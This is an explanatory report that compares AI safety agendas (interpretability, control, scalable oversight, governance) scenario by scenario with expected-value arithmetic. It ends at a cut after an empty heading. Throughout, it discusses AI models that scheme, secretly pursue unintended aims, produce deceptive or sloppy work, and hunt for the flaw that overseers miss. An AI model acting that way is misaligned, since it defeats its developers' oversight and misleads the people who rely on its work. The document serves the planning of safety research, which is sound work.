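# Choosing AI safety work by scenario: is an alignment agenda still the best bet in the world where it pays off?

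## The question and the four kinds of work it is asked about

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, especially by acting against the intentions of the people who build and use them. Researchers group their work into agendas, each with a shared method and aim. Nobody knows how AI will develop, so a researcher who defends an agenda usually describes a future in which it would reduce the risk. Defenders often don't establish whether the agenda is also the best thing to work on in that future.

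Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the leading AI developer Anthropic, hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing whether a model tends to lie, seek power or let users trick it past its safeguards. He tied the value of this research to a future in which the United States and other democracies are clearly ahead as AI becomes very powerful. They could then use part of their lead to get the scan working before they go further. He thought a lead of one or two years could determine whether they succeed.

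Suppose a developer has a year to work with and fears that its newest model is scheming, that is, deliberately and secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Interpretability researchers could spend the year looking for traces of this inside the model. The same money could instead pay staff to stage situations in which a schemer would see a chance to act, and watch what happens. They could also train small models to deceive and study how the deception develops, or restrict and monitor the model so closely that it could do little damage even if it were scheming. Anthropic has described a routine in which auditors examine a model with many methods in parallel, including interpretability, and the developer rewinds part of the training when the auditors find warning signs. The company could also use the year to try to gain more time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*,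 a summary of advice for a responsible developer with a lead of one to twelve months, includes using AI systems to develop technology for verifying international agreements and to produce demonstrations of risk that might persuade governments to act.

If the scan shows scheming, the developer still has to repair the model or persuade its competitors to hold back too. Otherwise a less careful company may build something similar a few months later.

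### The missing premise

The usual argument for an agenda is that agenda X would help in scenario S, and S could happen, so X is worth doing. This report calls S the agenda's payoff scenario. The argument holds if "worth doing" means only "better than nothing". But a researcher with one career or a funder with one budget needs a stronger conclusion, which requires the additional premise that nothing else would do more in S.

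The reverse check tests this premise. The usual argument starts from an agenda and finds a scenario that suits it, while the check starts from that payoff scenario and identifies which work, among all the agendas, would reduce the risk most if started today. The comparison is by marginal value, which is how much one more unit of work would reduce the risk given what others already do, so an agenda can fail simply because many people already work on it. An agenda that fails may still be worth pursuing, because one that comes second in its own best scenario may also come second in many others. Weighing that takes an expected-value formula, which multiplies what the work achieves in each scenario by the scenario's probability.

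*Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, a 2023 post, is probably the closest published version of the check. It mainly argues that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, it is "probably better to do it without it", especially when the aim is to counter deception. It also argues that if Google DeepMind announced today that it had found deception in a model, the company would more likely have found it through ordinary prompting than through interpretability alone.

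Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the post that this is the wrong way to reason about new science, since nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. The post's author replied that any research direction could be defended this way. Ngo also called interpretability the "clear best bet" for a principled understanding of how deep learning works. This claim compares interpretability with other research, which the usual argument does not do. Another commenter disputed it, arguing that mathematical theories of deep learning pursue such understanding more directly. Unforeseen uses also take time to appear, so Ngo's first argument is much stronger if powerful AI is decades away than if a developer has one year. The post's author has since become more hopeful about interpretability's progress but stands by the post's view of priorities.

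AI safety as a field may not need to settle on a single kind of work. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky prefers a playbook to a plan, because he thinks people have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety research barely grows from here. That is sensible for the field as a whole, but the next researcher to join it still has to choose what to work on.

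### Four agendas and their payoff scenarios

Interpretability researchers study the numbers that make up a model. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts a person can recognise, and for circuits, the chains through which features activate one another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to activate one for Austin. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and he thought this was a small fraction of the total. Most of this work aims to prevent hidden deception, which is hard to judge from a model's outward behaviour. Amodei compared relying on behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The work pays off in a scenario where a model behaves well in every test, its developer cannot tell whether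 to believe it, and there is time to look inside.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a more immediate version of that scenario on behalf of Anthropic's team. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so an overseer who only reads what a model writes may miss more. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, describes mounting concern within the field that much of the work has had no practical impact, and proposes judging it by the concrete decisions it makes possible elsewhere. Google DeepMind's team has itself moved part of the way towards the reverse check. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on the path to safe AI, chosen by comparative advantage.

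Control consists of safety measures meant to hold even if the AI is trying to defeat them. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* contrasts it with alignment, which here means ensuring that the AI is not scheming. A developer that works on both suffers a catastrophe from scheming only if both fail. Redwood, which did much to establish the control agenda, compares it to security at a serious company, which assumes that some employees may be working for an attacker and limits the harm they can do. Control pays off in a scenario where early AI is already very useful, particularly for research on making later AI safe, but may be scheming. Catching such an AI scheming counts as success, because developers would then have clear evidence of a serious problem and more reason to shut the AI down. Redwood does not expect control to work on arbitrarily powerful AI.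 It is meant to get developers safely through a limited period, and its value depends on somebody using that period well.

Scalable oversight is the search for methods of judging AI work that people cannot check unaided. Researchers might, for example, have one AI system criticise another's answer so that a human judge has a smaller question to settle. The aim is to prevent developers from rewarding, or relying on, work that only looks good. This matters most if developers ask AI systems to do alignment research, because they must then tell sound results from unsound ones. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith took some comfort from other fields sharing this difficulty. It can also slow the automation of research into more capable AI, and companies have commercial reasons to overcome it. But their solutions might arrive too late in the growth of AI to help, and mistakes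 in other fields may do less harm. A reader who replied to Carlsmith's essay saw a lasting imbalance, because developers can ultimately measure progress in capability by revenue but must rely on fallible human judgement to measure progress in alignment. The reverse check therefore depends heavily on which parts of the problem industry would solve anyway.

Governance covers the rules, agreements and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. Modest measures include laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. A more ambitious proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the principles of the proposed deal: ban rapid,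 AI-driven leaps in AI research; publish what happens in the data centres that train the most advanced models; let several companies in several countries reach similar levels; and keep progress reversible, so that new computing capacity is destroyed if the deal collapses. Governance work aims to prevent a race in which competitive pressure keeps everyone from being careful. It helps most when the technical problems can be solved, but not at racing speed, and when governments are willing to act.

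Governance differs from the other three agendas because it can bring about their payoff scenarios. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describe the deal as providing roughly a decade in which to solve alignment, among other things, so people still have to do the alignment work. Alignment work can also depend on governance. Amodei wanted export controls on chips to create a lead that would allow time for interpretability, and expected that without them the United States and China would reach powerful AI together, leaving no room to slow down. A reverse check on his scenario therefore has to cover whether the governance work is already done when the scenario begins, because if it is not, interpretability may have to wait for it.

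### What separates one scenario from another

Timelines are estimates of when AI will be able to do AI research, or most other work, without people. Short timelines favour work that is nearly ready. Amodei bet in 2025 that interpretability would become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, and warned that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Even at five years, the tool would not be ready until 2030. If powerful AI were due in 2027 and a developer used its whole lead to delay it by two years and work on interpretability, the tool would still be a year late. Amodei's answer was that partial progress helps too, and Anthropic had set itself the nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. That still leaves little time, and Anthropic wrote in 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside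 frontier labs*, that AI systems had begun to automate more of the process of building themselves.

Takeoff is the growth of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years. The speed matters for control because its supporters expect it to work only over a certain range of ability, and in a fast takeoff AI could pass through that range before people had used it to produce much safety research. In a slow takeoff, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems, and legislatures have time to respond.

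A third difference is how the early systems fail. They might scheme, or they might produce slop, which is output that looks right but is wrong, without any intent to deceive. A developer might ask an early AI how to align a much more powerful one and receive a plausible but mistaken answer. Nobody can safely test the answer by building the more powerful system, so the developer may trust it and go ahead. Control does little here because the AI isn't trying to defeat the safety measures, and a scan that correctly finds no scheming might even add to the false confidence. Better methods of oversight would help more. A related question, raised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in early 2026, is whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goals or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. A hot mess is easier to notice than slop, but an agenda aimed at schemers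 would be the wrong remedy for either.

Another factor is lead time, the number of months by which the leading developer is ahead, which it could use for safety work. Using the lead this way takes will from company leaders or governments. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts futures into five levels of such will, from strong international cooperation down to almost no effort. Near the bottom of that range, *Ten people on the inside* describes ten worried employees at a careless company who can introduce only safety measures that require few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way. The post raises the concern that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead, like the one in the opening example.

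Payoff scenarios usually combine several of these features, and each added feature makes the scenario less likely. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* identifies eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and the plan would fail if any one of them were false. The scenario in which interpretability work gets an unhurried year similarly requires a developer with a lead and the willingness to use it, a model that might be scheming, and tools that are almost good enough.

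The evidence on which agenda does the most in a given scenario consists of theoretical arguments, numerical estimates, detailed scenario plans, experiments, records of what companies and governments have done, and surveys of researchers. The experiments compare particular methods on particular tasks, and none measures the value of a whole agenda. Practical experience is also slow to correct mistakes. *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk* uses the term "hidden failure" for projects that achieve nothing, though the people running them never find out.

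## The arithmetic of the reverse check

The expected-value formula shows whether an agenda that fails the reverse check is still the best choice overall. Let s stand for a scenario, p(s) for its probability, and v(a,s) for the marginal value of agenda a in that scenario. The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen, so that their probabilities add up to 1. The expected value of one more unit of work on a is then

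V(a) = Σ p(s) × v(a,s)

where Σ means "add up over all the scenarios". A unit could be a year of one researcher's time or a million dollars. The value v is largest where the outcome hangs in the balance, and small where success or failure is nearly certain anyway. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used a two-scenario version of the formula to compare safety work aimed at AI that comes soon with work aimed at AI that comes later.

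### When failing the check is decisive

Call the payoff scenario s*. Suppose that agenda a achieves nothing in any other scenario, that a rival b does more than a in s*, and that b does no harm elsewhere. Suppose also that neither agenda changes how likely the scenarios are. Subtracting one expected value from the other gives

V(b) − V(a) = p(s*) × [v(b,s*) − v(a,s*)] + Σ p(s) × v(b,s)

where the sum now runs over every scenario except s*. The first term is positive, because b does more in s* and s* has some chance of happening. The sum is zero or more, because b does no harm. So b beats a.

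This result does not depend on p(s*), so two researchers who disagree about timelines can still agree that an agenda fails, provided they agree about what would happen in s*.

The condition about harm matters more when s* is unlikely. If s* has a probability of 0.1 and b does 2 points more good there, the expected gain from switching is 0.2 points. An average harm of just over 0.22 points in the other scenarios would cancel it. Such harm is quite possible, since some safety research also makes AI more capable, and a badly designed rule could slow careful developers more than careless ones.

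A supporter can also bias the comparison, probably unintentionally, by how they describe s*. If s* is "the world where interpretability starts working just in time", interpretability wins almost by definition. A fair description includes only conditions such as lead time, timelines and whether the model is scheming, and leaves open which research will succeed.

### When a loser should carry on

The proof no longer applies when an agenda has some value outside its payoff scenario, as most do. In an invented example, agenda a is an all-rounder that scores 4 in each of three scenarios. Its rivals b, c and d are specialists that each score 5 in one scenario and 1 in the other two.

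| Agenda | Scenario 1 (probability 0.40) | Scenario 2 (0.35) | Scenario 3 (0.25) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| b | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| c | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.4 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.0 |

Agenda a fails the reverse check whichever scenario its supporters name, but it is still the best choice overall by a wide margin. Agenda b would be the better bet only for someone more than 75% sure of scenario 1.

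A well-known puzzle in philosophy has the same structure. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) describes ten miners trapped in one of two shafts as floodwater approaches. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in and have only enough sandbags to block one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, and blocking the wrong one drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns. The rescuers know that blocking neither isn't the best action, wherever the miners are. But they clearly ought to do it, because it saves nine people, while blocking one shaft at even odds saves five on average.

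Kolodny and MacFarlane quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard on why knowing the best action in each case isn't enough. That knowledge gives only a ranking, while the decision also depends on how large the differences are. In the invented example, if option a scored 2 in every scenario instead of 4, it would still come second in each one, but its expected value would be 2.0, behind both b and c.

An agenda can still be the best choice overall if a rival does more in its payoff scenario, but its supporters then have to say where else it helps and roughly how much. Ngo's defence of interpretability as basic science can be read as such a claim, since a real understanding of deep learning should be useful in many futures. Control seems more specialised, because it does little against slop.

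Ryan Kidd's 2023 post *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes a method that can overlook all-rounders. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and "argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest score. Newcomers to the field estimate how likely AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each date, they write down the plan they would follow if they were certain of it. They then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk and choose the one that does best after weighting by probability. In the example above, they would list b, c and d, choose b, and never consider a.

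Kidd partly repairs this by recommending a blend of elements from the three plans, which the "~" in the title stands for, especially to people who are averse to risk. But a is the better choice even for someone who doesn't mind risk. A commenter also pointed out that people who plan as though they were certain of the date see no value in work that would help them estimate it.

### Crowded agendas

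Each person who joins an agenda usually adds less value than the one before. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that fields with many separate problems tend to have logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total effort adds the same benefit. His argument assumes that some problems are thousands of times harder than others, that the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. Researchers solve the easy problems early, so further progress takes more and more work.

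If returns are logarithmic, the next researcher's value is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total effort so far. So a newcomer to a field of 300 equally productive people adds five times as much as one joining a field of 1,500. Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule can break down near the beginning or end of a field. The rule may also fit AI safety badly if a single breakthrough would matter more than everything else.

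Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in some scenario scalable oversight has an importance weight of 6 and 300 researchers, while interpretability has a weight of 4 and 100 researchers. The next person would add 6/300 = 0.02 in oversight and 4/100 = 0.04 in interpretability. Interpretability therefore passes the check, and the next researcher should choose it even though oversight matters more. The best split of the 400 people is 240 in oversight and 160 in interpretability, where the next person would add 0.025 in either field.

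Crowding also changes the advice to follow the all-rounder. As people join a, its score falls from 4, and once it drops below 2.6 the next person should choose b. Even if everyone in the field agreed on every number, the field would still end up with a mixture. Ord makes a related point in *Broad Timelines*. He thinks uncertainty over when AI will transform the world should affect what each person does, and should affect even more how people divide the work.

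Cotton-Barratt did this calculation in a 2015 paper, using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. "Soon" meant within 20 years, and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away. The median estimate was that the soon scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one. But the researchers expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work in total, and they thought present work would be 1.5 times as well aimed at the soon problem. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work did about three times as much good when aimed at the soon scenario, even though that scenario was less likely.

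He then assumed instead that work done today attracts more work later. That lowered the ratio to 0.66, which favored the later problem. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and the individual estimates varied enough to reverse the result. The estimates are eleven years old, too old to use now, but the reversal still matters because the case for many agendas rests partly on the people they will attract.

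### Staying with what one does well

Few researchers are equally good at everything. If b scores 5 and a scores 4 for an average researcher, staying with a makes sense only for someone who is more than 25% better at a than at b, relative to the average researcher. If b scores 12, they have to be more than three times as good at a as at b, on the same relative measure.

Time spent retraining reduces the benefit of switching. Suppose someone has ten working years before powerful AI arrives and needs two of them to retrain. Switching would leave eight years of b, worth 8 × 5 = 40, and staying would give ten years of a, worth 10 × 4 = 40. With only three years left, switching would leave one year of b, worth 5, while staying would give three years of a, worth 12. Short timelines therefore make a failed check a weaker reason to move, at least for people with skills that don't transfer. Someone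 who hasn't specialised yet would lose much less by switching.

Comparative advantage also depends on what other people can do. *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, gives an example. Carlie would achieve 2 units in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would achieve 1 and 4. If both jobs have plenty of room, both should do outreach. If each job has room for only one person, they achieve 8 units in total with Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, and only 6 the other way round. Dave should then do research, even though he would achieve more in outreach and Carlie would be better than him at research.

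This only works if people respond to each other. If Dave will do outreach regardless, Carlie would add nothing there and should do research. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests starting with the job where one's marginal impact would be greatest, and adjusting when there is evidence about the other candidates, for instance from hiring managers. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* adds that taking a job a colleague would otherwise have taken also has value, because it frees the colleague to do something else.

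The same reasoning applies to leaving. If a researcher's replacement would do 90% as well at a, the agenda loses 0.4 points when the researcher leaves, rather than 4. The replacement's previous work also suffers, so the total loss is somewhat larger. Leaving does less harm to an agenda with many able applicants than to one that depends on a few specialists.

### Work that can wait

In the three-scenario example, someone who could wait until the scenario was clear and then pick the right specialist agenda would score 5 every time. If waiting reduced the value by a fifth, the score would be 4, the same as the all-rounder's. Funders can sometimes wait because they can spend their money later. Waiting is harder for researchers, and some scenarios never become clear. A developer may have to decide what to do with a model before anyone knows whether it is scheming.

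Toby Ord argued in a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project that the further away a risk is, the harder it is to see what will help. He thought that doing specific research early could have less than a tenth of the value of doing it later, while recruiting people or improving the field's direction could be worth ten times as much. Research that has to go through many stages in order is an exception and may need an early start. But Ord was planning for most of the risk from AI to arrive in 25 to 35 years. With five years left, new recruits have little time to become useful, and a researcher who waits may never do the work.

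Another reason to postpone some research is that AI may soon do it cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and improved them over many rounds. 28 people with at least a year's experience in safety research also contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

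The comparison was uneven because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Even so, someone planning to spend the next two years on a measurable failure of this kind should expect to compete with agents that cost much less.

Work that nobody knows how to grade is different. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that human judgement is systematically flawed on many alignment research tasks. It argues that AIs doing this research would tend to make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch, and that even correct results could add up to an overconfident safety assessment. If so, waiting for AI to do this research doesn't remove the need for people who can judge it.

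Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's 2025 post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* gives two simple models of what present work is worth. Suppose people contribute 10 units of research and AI contributes 90. If the contributions add, 10% more human work raises the total from 100 to 101, or 1%. If they multiply, 10% more human understanding raises the total by 10%, because people who understand a problem better can direct and judge AI's work better.

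A commenter doubted that people's ability to direct AI's work would be the limit for long. They expected it to be a bigger obstacle that developers couldn't safely use their more powerful models. So they thought oversight research would help any given topic more than expertise in that topic would, and would help every other topic too. The replies also suggest working now on problems where AI won't speed up progress much, such as policy and very conceptual questions, and on problems that a few years of effort could make easier for AI. *"Endgame safety" for AGI* rejects the argument that resources should move away from present safety work because researchers close to AGI will know more. Those researchers probably will know more, but they will have less time to use what they know.

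### Work that depends on other work

The formula has so far treated the scenarios' probabilities as fixed, but governance can change them, as export controls are meant to do in Amodei's scenario. A check that starts by assuming the scenario leaves out this effect.

The remedy is to add the value of making good scenarios more likely. To use invented numbers again, suppose a lead has a probability of 0.20, and things go well 60% of the time with a lead and 30% of the time without one. A unit of interpretability work raises the 60% to 62%, which adds 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004 to the overall chance of success. A unit of governance work raises the probability of a lead from 0.20 to 0.23, which adds 0.03 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.009, more than twice as much. If the probability of a lead were already 0.50, interpretability would add 0.010, slightly more than governance. Much the same reasoning applies in models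 that divide the risk into two stages, where controlling early AI helps only if people go on to align later AI.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, applies similar reasoning to individual research projects in *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress* (2025). He imagines friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without online maps. One works on the main problem, finding a highway for most of the trip, while the others try to help by planning smaller parts of the route. A well-planned stretch along the coast turns out to be useless because the main route runs inland. Wentworth concludes that people who aren't solving the main problem should look for partial solutions that will fit whatever the main solution turns out to be.

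This repeats the invented example, with possible solutions in place of scenarios. A part worth 10 that fits only one of five equally likely solutions has an expected value of 2, so a part worth 3 that fits all five is better.

One commenter doubted that science usually has a central problem of this kind. They preferred to ask how likely a result is to be useful in later work, which is easier to predict, and cited HIV treatment in rich countries as a valuable improvement that isn't a final solution. They admitted that this standard has a danger, because groups of problems can arise whose solutions are useful only to each other. Another commenter compared building only parts that fit every solution to playing a game using only strategies that ignore the opponent's moves. The second commenter also gave a 35% chance of finding a solution that is only partly robust but good enough to prevent human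 extinction. The higher that chance, the weaker Wentworth's argument, because partial solutions can then help even if nobody solves the main problem.

### Plans with fewer conditions

Michael Dickens argues in *We need breadth first AI safety plans* that people should concentrate on paths to success that depend on the fewest conditions. If each of the eight conditions he finds in Google's plan had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be only 43%. He prefers plans with alternatives, in which one measure still works if another's condition turns out to be false. Three measures that each have an independent 50% chance of working give an 87.5% chance that at least one does.

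Counting conditions is only a rough guide. Three independent conditions with a 70% chance each all hold 34% of the time, while eight at 90% all hold 43% of the time. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that the joint probability is what matters. Alternatives can also fail together, since a developer in a hurry might drop all three measures at once. And a more likely path can have a lower expected value if it achieves less. A path that works half the time and is worth 2 has an expected value of 1, while one that works a tenth of the time and is worth 20 has an expected value of 2.

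Dickens thinks the broadest published plan is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which considers four possible futures. On his reading, their preferred strategy, "Off Switch and Halt", depends on the fewest conditions. But stopping AI development requires political agreement, which may be harder to achieve than several technical conditions combined. A commenter on his post doubted that a broad plan could exist. The commenter thought that nothing would work if AI became vastly superhuman without warning during a single training run, and that otherwise people would have to rely on a chain of AI systems, each aligning its successor. If that is right, many apparently separate plans depend on the same condition, and adding more of them helps less than it would if they were independent.

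### The check as a procedure

1. Describe the payoff scenario without assuming that any particular research succeeds. Include the timelines, the lead time, how the AI is likely to fail, and what other people will already have done.

2. List the work that could start today, including governance that would make the scenario more likely and the option of saving resources for later. Estimate what one more person or dollar would add to each, and leave out whatever industry or cheaper AI researchers would do anyway.

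3. Compare the agenda with the best rival, allowing for the researcher's own skills, the time needed to retrain, and who would replace them. If the agenda still loses, has no value in other scenarios, and the rival does no harm there, switch.

4. If the agenda does have value elsewhere, estimate both in the other scenarios and weight the results by probability. Add at least one all-rounder to the comparison, since a list of the best work for each scenario can leave it out.

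5. Change the least certain numbers by a factor of two and see whether the answer changes. If it does, prefer work that would help to settle those numbers or that would still be useful after a switch, and repeat the check when people move between agendas or the timelines change.

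## Which scenarios deserve the most weight

Evaluating an agenda that helps in several scenarios requires weighting each scenario by both its probability and its leverage, which is the expected effect of one's work if that scenario comes about. In the usual model of how effort affects survival, the same work can have many times as much effect in one scenario as in another.

### The success curve

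Let p be the probability that humanity survives the arrival of powerful AI. The odds of survival are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, L, are the natural logarithm of the odds. The model assumes that a given amount of safety work always adds the same amount to the log-odds, which means that it multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start. This is reasonable if nobody knows how hard the problem is and success depends on whether progress outruns the difficulty. As effort grows, p then follows an S-shaped curve with the slope

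dp/dL = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, so a little extra work raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 1%. The curve is also flat near p = 1. Doubling the odds raises p from 50% to 67%, but only from 1% to 2% or from 99% to 99.5%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the low end in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about a company that builds drones to buy and sell goods. A security expert puts the odds against the drones being secure at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance that the drones are secure would still round to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to 47%.

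Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argues from the curve that researchers who think catastrophe is unlikely should plan for worlds worse than they expect, because their effort adds little in worlds that will probably turn out fine. He argues that those who think catastrophe is more likely than not should plan for worlds better than they expect. For example, an optimist who doubts that ordinary training produces schemers might still work on the case where it does, and a pessimist who expects a reckless race might prepare for the case where some developer has time to spare.

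One commenter objected that 50% isn't special. If everyone already works on the middling worlds, a newcomer may achieve more by working on a neglected one. The problem may also be easier to work on in the safer worlds, and the people and organisations that form around one scenario can often switch to another.

The rule also depends on how a project combines with other efforts. If a project offers a separate way to succeed that works 2% of the time, however the other efforts go, it raises p by 0.02 × (1 − p), which is about 2 percentage points when p is 0.01 and 1 point when p is 0.5. A backup like this helps most where the main plan is likely to fail. If a project instead makes one necessary step 2% more reliable, it raises p by 0.02 × p, so it helps most where everything else is going well. Interpretability looks more like a necessary step than a backup in the scenario where a developer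 scans its model for scheming, because the scan is useful only if the developer can and will act on the result.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

Safety researchers often plan for bad scenarios for reasons unrelated to the success curve, and Shlegeris thinks that people confuse these reasons. The most familiar reason, and the basis for AI control, is that they face an adversary. If an AI is scheming and ten people look for tricks in its proposals, it will search for the trick they miss, so blocking nine of its ten possible tricks achieves little.

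Training is different because it isn't aimed at producing a schemer. Schemers might still be common among the models it could produce, but it matters how common. If half of those models were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting an aligned model. A researcher who treats training as an enemy will reject measures that make schemers rarer without ruling them out, even though such measures could be very valuable.

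Another reason to plan for a pessimistic scenario is that the resulting methods apply more generally. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they don't think this is usually true, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Alignment researchers have developed some training methods on the assumption that they will have no interpretability tools. They expect to have some, but want an alternative in case the tools fall short.

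Supporters of these arguments have to reply differently when a critic calls a scenario far-fetched. A supporter of control can answer that an intelligent opponent seeks out far-fetched failures. Someone who relies on the success curve has to concede that the scenario is unlikely and show that their work would help enough in that scenario to make up for its low probability.

A method that is good enough under worst-case assumptions is also good enough in ordinary cases, but such a method may not exist. One machine-learning researcher who commented on Shlegeris's argument expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, and had more hope that lessons from present systems would carry over to AGI.

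### Planning for a convenient world

Because of the success curve, people who are losing are tempted to plan for worlds in which they could win. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an investor in the drone company hears how hard security is and suggests assuming the expert is wrong, because she could only succeed if he were. The expert can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime. Anyone who does it regularly adds one unlikely assumption to another until the world they are planning for has almost no chance of being real.

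If a scenario depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, it has a 0.8% chance of happening. To match a rival in expected value, work that is useless outside that scenario has to do 125 times as much good inside it as the rival does on average across all scenarios.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* responds to a later, gloomier essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was very likely doomed. He proposed that people raise the log-odds of survival anyway, with a mindset he called "dying with dignity". The response accepts his outlook and goal for the sake of argument but rejects that mindset as demotivating. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game, and a player with one out should play as though that card will come.

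The advice to assume the convenient scenario suits a card player, who has only one game to win and no better way to play the hand. A researcher choosing between agendas has many possible futures to consider, and the convenient one may be far less likely than the rest. Measuring progress in log-odds doesn't help with this choice either, because doubling the odds counts the same at 1% as at 50%, even though it saves far more expected lives at 50%.

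Weighting scenarios by impact is sounder than conditioning on impact. People who condition on impact plan as if they were in the scenario where they could make the most difference. Weighting means estimating how likely each scenario is separately from how much difference one could make in it, then multiplying the two.

Suppose the political appetite for AI regulation is measured from 0 to 10, with low values the most likely and the probability falling in a straight line to zero at 10. Suppose too that an advocate can do most around 5, because any law will be too weak at lower values and good laws will pass without help at higher ones. If what the advocate can do falls off fairly steeply on either side of 5, nearly two thirds of their expected impact lies between 4 and 6, although there is only a 20% chance of landing there. An advocate who assumed a value of 5 would ignore the other 80%,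 and would miss that most of the remaining impact lies below 4. They could do equally well at 3 and at 7, but 3 is more than twice as likely and so deserves more than twice the weight.

Continuing to think about the neglected scenarios is also useful because estimates of what is possible change. Someone who works only on a scenario with a 5% probability should switch to one with a 10% probability if it turns out to be equally workable, but they may not notice if they have stopped thinking about it.

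### Takeoff and neglected work

A researcher's leverage depends on how many others are working on the problem, and takeoff speed affects that number. Shlegeris argued in 2022 that a slow takeoff would draw in many researchers from outside the safety field, and that some of the field's current work would then no longer be neglected. If returns are logarithmic, the next researcher adds only a tenth as much once total effort has grown tenfold. In a fast takeoff the newcomers never arrive, and the people already in the field may do most of the safety work.

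Someone planning for a slow takeoff should therefore look for problems that newcomers will overlook or reach too late. Newcomers will probably start with faults that customers notice, such as unreliable answers, so parts of scalable oversight would become crowded. They are more likely to overlook models that hide their aims, because customers wouldn't notice the problem.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued in reply to a forum question on much the same issue that present alignment research is a top priority whether AI takeoff is fast or slow. (He disclosed that it is also his job.) In both cases, he says, the goal is a low "alignment tax", the extra time, money and computing power needed to do a task safely. In a fast takeoff with one winner, some developers will accept the tax and others won't, and a low tax makes it more likely that a careful developer wins. In a slow takeoff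 with many developers, a low tax makes it more likely that they all accept it. They are much more likely to accept 1% more training time than a hundred times the computing power and three extra years of tests.

He also warned against leaving alignment until a slow takeoff is under way. Engineers can have faulty software in front of them and still not know how to fix it. Once someone finds a fix, every important developer has to adopt it, which could take years or decades. A ten-year takeoff would leave enough time only if the solution were simple, cheap and obvious to everyone.

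He also described about a dozen research programmes that might lead to AGI, and argued that alignment researchers should identify the safest one while people could still choose between them. Developers have since put most of their money into large language models, so this argument now applies mainly to longer timelines in which progress with those models stalls.

The questioner agreed that technical safety work was a priority but thought a slow takeoff changed which kind was best. They thought it would favour work on neural networks over abstract theories of agency and give developers more than one attempt at the technical problem, but make many coordination problems harder. Byrnes agreed that more attempts would make alignment less hard. His argument supports alignment research as a whole, but the speed of takeoff still matters for the reverse check, which compares agendas within that research.

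### Which world an agenda saves

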